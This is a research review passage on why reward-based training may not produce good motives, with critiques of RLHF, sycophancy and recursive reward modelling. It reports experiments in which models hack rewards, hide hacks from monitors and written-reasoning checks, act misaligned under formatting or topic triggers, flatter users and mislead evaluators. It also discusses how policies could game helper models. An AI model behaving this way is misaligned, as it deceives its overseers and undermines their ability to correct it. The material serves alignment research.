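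How the permission is conveyed seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* also tried to inoculate models by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Tests suggested that the models had absorbed the intended belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. A related technique in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by the strength of their evaluation, in the hope that models will generalise to stronger evaluation later. Only two small experiments support it so far.

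Several apparent remedies hide emergent misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, less than 0.4% of the time. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time.

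The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Later training on good behaviour helped more. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code alone, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. This cut the rate of misalignment under the Python instruction to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the instruction. A developer who tested the model only on the standard questions, without that instruction, would have seen almost no misalignment.

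Models trained with inoculation prompting, a method Anthropic has used in production training, can still be misaligned under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. Misalignment reappeared under harmless prompts, including one that called the model a truth-seeking AI. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, they had the model learn from its own responses, which is closer to reinforcement learning. It then behaved well under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, but the exact prompt still produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% when the model learned from another model's responses.

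These models learned by imitation, without any reward, so the problem is not confined to outcome-based training. The results also weaken Belrose and Pope's argument about small changes in input, because a formatting instruction was enough to change the models' behaviour sharply. The models behaved differently in different contexts, but nothing suggests that they behaved well in order to get deployed, so they are not examples of scheming.

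Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained different starting models with the same rewards. They first trained some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to follow a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded those copies and the original for answering harmful requests when these were phrased as maths problems.

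After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the constitution-trained models averaged 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the rule probably did not cause the delay.

The models differed more in how they reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its own, and often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded hacking in coding tasks, all the models learned to hack. The constitution-trained models still hacked less than the original on text-based tasks unlike those in training, but monitors caught a smaller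 share of their coding hacks. The rewards strongly influenced the behaviour they targeted, and the starting model affected much of the rest.

### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that aims at the grader's approval acts just like one that aims at the developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these motives by changing what models believed, fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other was taught the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

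Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Each version was given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could not complete the task without breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty |
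|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also used beliefs about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less.

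Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. In a test of one coding style, Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that Redwood Research had trained to tamper with their tests. On average, reversing the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of the ordinary gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and that of the reward-hacking version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the reward-hacking one.

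These results support Turner's later concession more than his original argument. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a tendency to act on beliefs about grading. But the evidence that this tendency grew during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. Because the method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as part of a longer plan, the results are evidence of reward-seeking and of one precondition for scheming, but not of scheming itself.

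Simple reward-seekers may be easy to spot at first. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", in which developers give a model real control over its own reward in an isolated setting and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. But if developers then train against what they find, the model may learn to distrust such offers, or training may favour a model that gives up reward now to be deployed later.

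Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that the motives of such AIs can shift during deployment, for example as copies of a model influence one another through shared context, so good test results at launch might not hold later.

### What the objection establishes

If the same rewards can produce different motives, reward alone can't guarantee good ones, but this doesn't mean bad motives are likely. The inoculation experiments suggest that developers can influence motives through the prompt, the data or the starting model, without changing the reward.

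The effect of giving a model a good character early in training may depend on how much reinforcement learning it undergoes. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine its behaviour. On that view, a good character instilled early could shape what the model learns from later rewards. But Anthropic is less confident that this account will remain accurate if post-training continues to grow, as it expects.

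That uncertainty is close to Byrnes's condition. People who think reinforcement learning mostly adjusts a character formed in pretraining can accept that reward is insufficient and remain fairly optimistic, while those who expect it to replace that character have much less reason for optimism. Khursheed and colleagues' results partly support both positions, because 120 steps overcame a rule in the constitution but some of the constitution's other effects survived. The dispute has little to do with the choice between human feedback, recursive reward modelling, debate and constitutional scoring.

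### Rewards that read the model's internals

Two policies that behave alike could earn different rewards if the reward also depended on the network's internal activity. Suppose a tool produces a reading *h* of that activity, and the reward becomes *r*(*x*, *y*, *h*). The developer could then favour the summariser that represents the reader's safety over the one that represents the judge. But policies that match in both behaviour and readings would still earn the same reward, so the reward could distinguish more motives than before, but not all of them.

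Some evidence suggests that models' internals contain the relevant information. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been affecting what the model did.

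Rewarding a model based on such readings is riskier than only observing them. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" could also describe a policy that fakes the internal signs of sincerity. Training can also reinforce any internal workings that the tool misreads, even without deliberate faking. Similarly, Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for mentioning hacks in its written reasoning led it to hack without mentioning it.

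Byrnes partly agreed with the commenter. He thinks human social and moral instincts depend on rewards that use a crude reading of the brain's own activity, so he hopes that some rewards of this kind would avoid his argument. Not all of them would, and he thinks the curiosity reward makes alignment harder. Byrnes has not worked out exactly which of these rewards would help, and calls this the main unsatisfying part of his post.

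A developer can use such a tool more cautiously by keeping it out of the reward and treating it as a test. If the test finds a bad motive, the developer can change the prompts, data or starting model and train again. Repeating this until the test finds no bad motive also selects for models that the tool misreads, as Mallen and Shlegeris's account of developer iteration implies. But a few retries select for such models far less strongly than thousands of updates that reward the policy for good readings.

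## Objections to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Critics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often cite the 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues, which describes 23 problems with it. The survey labels 13 of them "tractable" and 10 "fundamental". The "fundamental" problems are reasons to replace RLHF with another method only if that method would avoid them.

### The ten "fundamental" problems

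The first column below paraphrases the survey. The other two columns are not the survey's own, and give the results of the substitution test.

| Problem | What would remove it | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge difficult work well | A flawless judge | All fallible evaluators |
| People can be misled, so a policy can game their ratings | A flawless judge | All fallible evaluators |
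| Better feedback costs more | Largely, AI judges in place of people | Methods that rely on human judges |
| Richer kinds of feedback take more effort | Largely, AI judges in place of people | Methods that rely on human judges |
| A reward function cannot easily represent one person's values | A flawless judge, if a single number can represent them at all | All training on a score |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | None of the replacements | Alignment in general |
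| A reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels | A flawless judge who scores every output directly | All methods with a learned reward model |
| Optimising an imperfect score leads to reward hacking | A flawless judge | All fallible evaluators |
| A policy can do badly in deployment even if every training reward was correct | None of the replacements | All learning from finite data |
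| The best policy for a task often seeks power | Approving steps, where the power pays off later in the task | Mainly consequence-based reward |

Each of the ten objections also applies to at least one of the other three methods, so none is specific to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two about the cost of feedback come closest to being specific, but they still apply to debate and recursive reward modelling, which also need human judges.

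Casper and colleagues write that many of the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are not unique to it. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. (They twice write that such problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but their discussion makes clear that they mean the opposite.) Some of these fundamental problems would affect any other method too, although the definition seems to imply that another method would solve them. In an appendix, they describe the problem of representing a diverse society as a limitation of alignment itself, and no method can guarantee good behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

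Casper and colleagues call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft. They label raters' careless mistakes tractable, while conceding that nobody can eliminate them, and label the fact that raters can be misled fundamental, because nobody can fully overcome human fallibility. The best reason to treat these problems differently is that random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, whereas training pushes the policy towards whatever misleads people.

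Several objections that depend on hiring human raters are tractable. For example, a malicious rater could plant a backdoor by approving harmful behaviour whenever a chosen phrase appears. Raters paid a fixed amount per item have a reason to hurry, and some may use a chatbot to do the work.

Casper and colleagues describe only two problems as unique to human feedback. Both come from training a reward model and a policy together, and they label both "tractable". Recursive reward modelling and the 2022 version of constitutional training also combine a reward model with a policy, so even these two problems are not unique to human feedback.

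In the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask many people to compare outputs, pool the answers, and train a reward model to predict them. This procedure is specific to the method, although other methods borrow parts of it, and developers can change each part and still use human feedback.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which output a rater prefers, but not by how much. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of output, which could be two styles of summary for the chemical plant report. Raters always value a plain summary at 1. They value a summary that emphasises a buried hazard at 10 if they recognise the hazard, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The summary that emphasises the hazard has an average value of 4, but raters prefer the plain one 60% of the time.

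A reward model that fits these choices scores the plain summary about 0.4 points higher. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the plain summary by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the two styles start out equally likely, the policy writes the plain one about 98% of the time, and its summaries have an average value of about 1.05.

Better judges would solve this version of the problem, because a flawless judge would always recognise the hazard. But the plain summary can also win when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the warning is worth 10 to the 40% of readers who are engineers and nothing to the rest, and the prompt doesn't reveal who is asking. Every comparison is then correct for the reader who made it, yet the plain summary still wins 60% of the time. Better judging would not help here, but asking for numerical ratings would, because the summary with the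 warning would average 4 and the plain one 1.

Casper and colleagues report that numerical ratings take more effort than comparisons, are often poorly calibrated, vary more between raters, and depend on the order in which raters see the examples. One compromise is to let raters show the strength of a preference on a slider, but this requires a more complicated model of how each person uses the slider.

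Other methods also lose information about how much better one answer is than another if their judges only pick the better one. A debate judge names a winner, and the feedback model in the 2022 constitutional method chooses between two replies. That model's probabilities measure its confidence in the choice rather than how much better the chosen reply is.

### Disagreement treated as noise

Raters often disagree. The survey cites three projects in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. But the usual reward model is trained as if all the comparisons came from one person who sometimes chooses at random.

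Casper and colleagues cite a proof that comparisons cannot separate a mixture of different preferences without further context. Suppose 65% of raters firmly prefer short summaries and 35% firmly prefer detailed ones. Pooling their answers gives the same data as if every rater mildly preferred short summaries and chose them 65% of the time. It is therefore impossible to tell from the pooled data whether there are two groups with different needs or one group with a mild preference.

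Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If both styles start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy favours short summaries by about 490 to 1, so the third of raters who prefer the other style get it about 0.2% of the time. With β = 0.5, they get it about 22% of the time.

Who forms the majority depends partly on who the developer hires. According to the survey, OpenAI reported that about half its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, and it selected raters whose judgements agreed with those of its researchers. Studies have found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after training on human feedback, but nobody has established why.

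A better judge cannot settle disagreements among the people who give feedback, because somebody must first decide whose preferences count. Developers can stop treating disagreement as noise by recording who made each judgement and modelling groups separately, or by adapting the policy to individual users. These changes are possible within human feedback, but they do not resolve a real conflict over what a shared system should do. Switching methods would only give that decision to different people, such as the judges in a debate or the people who write a constitution.

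### A reward model that goes out of date

A reward model learns from outputs that the policy produced at an earlier stage. As training continues, the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those, and the reward model scores these new outputs less reliably.

The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons periodically. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing: very frequent updates waste information in existing comparisons, while infrequent ones let the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Developers will find it hard to tell when an update is due without labels for the policy's current outputs. Two partial warning signs are how far the policy has moved from its starting point and how much separately trained reward models disagree.

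New comparisons can also fail to correct the reward model's errors. Suppose it underrates summaries that mention equipment failures. The policy writes fewer of them, so fewer appear in the next batch of comparisons. Eventually raters may stop seeing such summaries and be unable to show that they like them. Features that the reward model overrates also become more common. Casper and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

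Even with perfect labels for the first batch of outputs, a reward model can score later outputs wrongly because it has to extrapolate to them. A flawless judge would remove this problem only by scoring every new output directly. Any method with a learned reward model has the same problem, although an AI judge can supply new labels more cheaply than people can.

### Raters misled by persuasive output

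If raters approve of convincing work, training can make a policy more convincing without making it more accurate. The survey cites a 2022 study in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, despite having unlimited time.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes raters' mistakes more common. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to evaluate it and could run their own tests.

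| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

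Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on the two simplest available tests rather than on human ratings, because their evaluators also tended to write only a few simple tests. If the result is sound, it applies to any evaluator that checks only the easy cases, including an automatic one.

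Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness, which approximates a flawless judge. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the failure comes from fallible evaluation, and that a better judge could reduce it without a change of method.

However, the experiments now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may largely explain a significant portion of the findings. The bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and especially easy to hack. When they fixed these problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

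Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The argument that this incentive exists does not depend on these experiments, but the figures in the table are poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

### Flattery and the April 2025 update

There is better evidence for flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy. A sycophantic model affirms a user's beliefs or says what the user wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

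On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

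The new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the influence of other reward models that had held flattery in check. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but positive results from user trials persuaded OpenAI to release it. Those trials had much the same weakness as the clicks, because both relied on what users liked at the time. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that if human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two will tend to fail together.

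A better evaluator could have prevented this, and OpenAI already had better evaluators: the reward models whose influence the clicks weakened. Changing the balance of evaluators had been enough to cause the problem, so the company did not need a different training method. The episode is therefore strong evidence against giving users' immediate reactions too much weight, but much weaker evidence against human feedback in general.

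### When training increases flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which optimisation makes flattery more common. Suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief, and the starting model endorses that belief in a share *p* of its replies. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the replies that endorse the belief, where *r* is the reward, and *m*₀ the same average over those that correct it. Under the standard objective with a drift penalty, the best policy changes the share of endorsing replies by

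$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

The change is positive only if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model endorses the belief 20% of the time. If every endorsing reply scores half a point more than every correcting one, endorsement rises to about 40%. If the correcting replies score half a point more instead, it falls to about 8%. A more factually accurate model that starts at 1% rises only to about 2.7%, even when endorsing replies score half a point more.

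A reward model learns to favour flattery from comparisons between a reply that endorses the user's view and one that corrects it. If the model can fit the raters' choices exactly, whether it favours flattery on average depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the endorsing reply. Raters might choose that reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The reward model would then slightly favour correction on average, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones.

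Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score flattery above correction. They added wrong beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 replies endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. The endorsing replies received a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then used best-of-*n* sampling to select a model's replies, increasing *n* led to more flattery on the prompts where the reward for it was higher and less on the others.

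This result counts against the stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that flattery is built into comparison data and that no amount of such data can remove it. More data from equally biased raters would preserve the bias. But the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so comparisons can teach a model to disagree with users if raters reward disagreement.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks come from the people who wrote the prompts, but one incident is not a test of the conjecture. Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, which would stop training from increasing flattery while otherwise changing the policy as little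 as possible. The penalty requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Where flattery begins

Training on preferences may not be the source of most flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery at successive training stages in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its three tests covered factual answers that a user disputes, opinions that a user expresses, and personal advice.

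After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, each model's flattery score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

In one of the models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most at a still later stage, by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. This is only one result, but it suggests that removing human judges doesn't necessarily prevent flattery.

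Yang and colleagues point out that other AI models wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, and those models had undergone preference training. Some of the flattery may therefore have come indirectly from human preferences. The three models also learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Larger models may behave differently.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found that two kinds of flattery begin at different stages of training. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about its origin.

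Even before any post-training, every model gave weight to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B," and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But models without post-training mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

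Post-training also makes models more confident in their answers, which can hide sycophancy on simpler tests. A confident model may keep its answer when the prompt suggests a wrong one, even though the suggestion influences it as much as before. Post-trained models adopted a wrong answer 12–52% of the time when the original question suggested it, and 61–100% of the time when the user suggested it after the model had answered.

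The models already tended to back down after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In OLMo 2, later training stages strengthened this tendency. Tülu 3 was most likely to back down after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made it less likely to do so.

A flawless judge would penalise flattery from any source, including habits the model learned before preference training. Switching to debate, recursive reward modelling or a constitution would not by itself penalise those habits if the developer started from the same fine-tuned model. The new evaluator would still have to recognise flattery and penalise it, and the Tülu 3 result suggests that ordinary preference comparisons can sometimes do that too.

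## Objections to recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling keeps the human judge and the reward model, so most objections to human feedback apply to it too. It adds a chain of models in which each one, once trained, helps people judge the work of the next. The objections specific to the method concern this chain.

Recursive reward modelling works only if judging a piece of work is easier than producing it and people can split the judging into parts that existing helper models can do. Otherwise, a helper would have to be as capable as the model it helps to judge, and developers would have no way to train it.

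### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues support the first assumption with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can take as much work as giving one. For these, they suggest asking for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than producing it.

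The same analogy also shows where the assumption is weak. Nobody knows a quick general way to check a claim that *no* such round trip exists, and much of judging involves claims that something is absent. If a helper reports that a summary leaves out the failed valves, the contractor can confirm it in a minute by opening page 31. But if the helper points out no omissions, the contractor would have to read nearly the whole report to confirm that the summary leaves out nothing important.

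In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the faults in summaries, with or without eight critiques written by a model. People with critiques found about 50% more faults. Some summaries contained a fault that the writer had hidden on purpose. People found 27% of these faults without critiques and 45% with them, so more than half still went undetected. The models were also better at recognising flawed answers than at explaining what was wrong, and a model that can't explain a fault is of little use to a human judge. This gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models.

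OpenAI continued this work with a critic for computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Reviewers who saw its critiques found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for a second reviewer working without them. The 24% appears to cover only answers that the critic had flagged, which would make the critic look better than it is. The critic also invented bugs more often than people did, although a person working with the critic invented fewer than the critic alone.

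OpenAI now uses an automatic reviewer throughout its engineering work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. With a smaller computing budget, however, its performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

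The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, goes further and argues that for coding agents, checking a sophisticated solution reliably is now harder than producing it, when it used to be easier. This conflicts with OpenAI's result less than it seems to. OpenAI measured how easily a reviewer finds bugs that people have already confirmed. The Qwen Team asks whether a program does everything its user wanted, including things the user never wrote down. Answering that requires ruling out every fault.

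### Errors that pass from level to level

A mistaken helper can lead people to misjudge the next model, which then becomes a helper itself. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes grow or shrink along the chain. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let *e*ₙ be the share of wrong judgements at level *n*, and suppose each level adds a fresh error of 2% and passes on *k* times the error from the level below:

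$$e_n=0.02+k\,e_{n-1},\qquad e_0=0$$

After five levels, the error is about 26% if *k* is 1.5, 10% if *k* is 1, and about 4% if *k* is 0.5. If *k* is below 1, the error never exceeds 2%/(1 − *k*), no matter how many levels there are, but if *k* is 1 or more, it keeps growing until the judgements are worthless.

No published experiment appears to have measured *k* in a full recursive training run. Leike and colleagues suggest reducing *k* with groups of helpers that check one another. If three helpers are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all fail on the same cases. Lu (2026) proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially with the number of independent checks, provided that each check is right at least two-thirds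 of the time. Lu notes that correlated calls to an AI judge do not meet the independence condition.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a measurement. A model read two answers to a question, criticised them and gave its own answer. At the second level it did the same with two critiques, and at the third with two critiques of critiques. The table gives its accuracy at the third level.

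| What the model read | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct critiques | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| One correct, one wrong | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Two wrong critiques | 2.7% | 1.3% |

From these figures, *k* appears to be just below one. Suppose each critique has a small probability *e* of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the model reads one correct and one wrong critique about 2*e* of the time and errs in nearly half of those cases, so its error rate is just under *e*. If the two critiques always fail together, it reads two wrong ones *e* of the time and almost always errs, so its error rate is again just under *e*. But the researchers selected questions that the models usually got wrong, and neither model had special training in criticism.

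People did better at the same exercise. On school mathematics questions, their accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques, and 94% at the third level of critique. Some of the improvement came from the extra work behind each later answer, since a majority vote over independent answers reached 86% with the same total effort.

The participants then judged AI answers and critiques on harder questions. On the mathematics questions, they scored 44% unaided and 69% after reading pairs of answers from a model that scored 63%. A third level of criticism lowered their accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in the other, but each drop was only one to three answers in 64. The study therefore gives good evidence that the first levels of criticism help, but leaves the value of the third uncertain.

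None of these participants or models faced a policy trained against their judgements, and such training could push *k* well above one. Suppose a helper misses 2% of hazards, and the ones it misses are all phrased in maintenance jargon such as "did not meet acceptance criteria". It would appear 98% reliable on an ordinary test. But a summariser that is rewarded whenever a hazard goes unnoticed could learn to describe every hazard in that jargon.

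Mistakes can spread without recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that an early error can corrupt the end of a single long chain of reasoning. But extra levels of recursion can cause further problems. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a language model could pass parts of a long input to further model calls. One level of these calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on a difficult benchmark from 0% to 42.1%, but a second level led to endless sub-calls and invented content. The experiment used only 20 samples per condition and involved no reward modelling, so it suggests at most that deeper recursion could cause problems there too.

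### Tasks that do not split

Leike and colleagues warn that the parts into which the evaluation is split must together cover everything, because the policy may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an undesirable direction. They imagine training a model to write a fantasy novel, with helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar, track character development and assess the flow of the prose. A novel could do well on all of these and still be dull.

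In the chemical plant report, the most serious danger might come from a combination of facts. Suppose chapter 3 mentions that the plant will raise its operating pressure in spring, and page 31 records the two failed valves. A helper that lists hazards chapter by chapter could rate both as moderate, and the contractor would never learn that together they are urgent. The same problem arises in code, where a bug can depend on many distant lines. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs of this kind.

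Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a split and another criticise it by naming aspects it omits. This would catch some gaps, but it relies on the second model to notice that something is missing, which is the hardest kind of judgement to check. They also suggest judging a split by its eventual real-world results, but that would bring back consequence-based reward, with its incentive to influence later measurements.

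Recursive reward modelling can miss a flaw that depends on the connection between two parts of a report if different AI helpers check each part. This objection applies to any method that divides the evaluation. Debate faces a related problem with obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw is hard to locate among many plausible steps. A person who reads the whole report avoids errors caused by dividing it, but with only twenty minutes they might miss the same connection. An incomplete division can therefore still be an improvement, but it becomes dangerous if people treat the helpers' findings as complete.

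### Helpers with the policy's blind spots

A developer could save money by using the same model as both policy and helper. Leike and colleagues allow for this, and OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model. However, the policy and helper may then fail in the same places.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after accounting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model scored 41%. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases.

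Their measure of similarity extends a simpler one. If *c* is the share of questions on which two models are either both right or both wrong, the simpler measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{observed}}-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If one model is the policy and the other is its helper, the helper would be wrong on 55% of the questions the policy gets wrong, even though its overall error rate is only 10%.

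Ordinary monitoring can miss bugs that both the generator and the reviewer overlook. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully AI-generated changes, compared with 53% on human ones, and conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But these rates count only the comments the reviewer made, so they leave out any bugs it failed to flag.

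A developer can use helpers trained on different data or made by another company, but the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests this will help less over time. The same objection applies to the feedback model in constitutional training and to debaters that are copies of one model.

A helper that shared the policy's hidden aim would be worse than one that shared its blind spots. A helper that overlooks technical phrases does so whether or not they matter, but one with the same hidden aim would fail to report the specific evidence that could expose that aim.

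### The bootstrapping problem

Helpers are meant to make a new model trustworthy, which requires them to be trustworthy already. The method is not completely circular, because people judge the first helper without AI assistance. However, they can check only its behaviour on easy tasks, and good behaviour there does not establish its motives. Leike and colleagues also expect people to do a smaller share of the judging as the chain gets longer, and to leave more of the details to automated systems. This would make a fault in an early helper harder to notice.

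Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning when the reward function gets smarter in parallel with the model being trained. The model would then never get far ahead of its overseers. Byrnes replied that AI overseers would still miss some violations and might be scheming themselves. Scheming would be especially serious in a chain of overseers, because every later overseer depends on the early ones.

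The Qwen Team found that no fixed reward stays effective as a coding agent improves, which supports the premise behind Christiano's hope. Their results also show that upgrading the evaluator can work. After they added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But engineers made these upgrades after studying hacks they could recognise, whereas recursive reward modelling would have to work even when people need AI help to recognise a hack.

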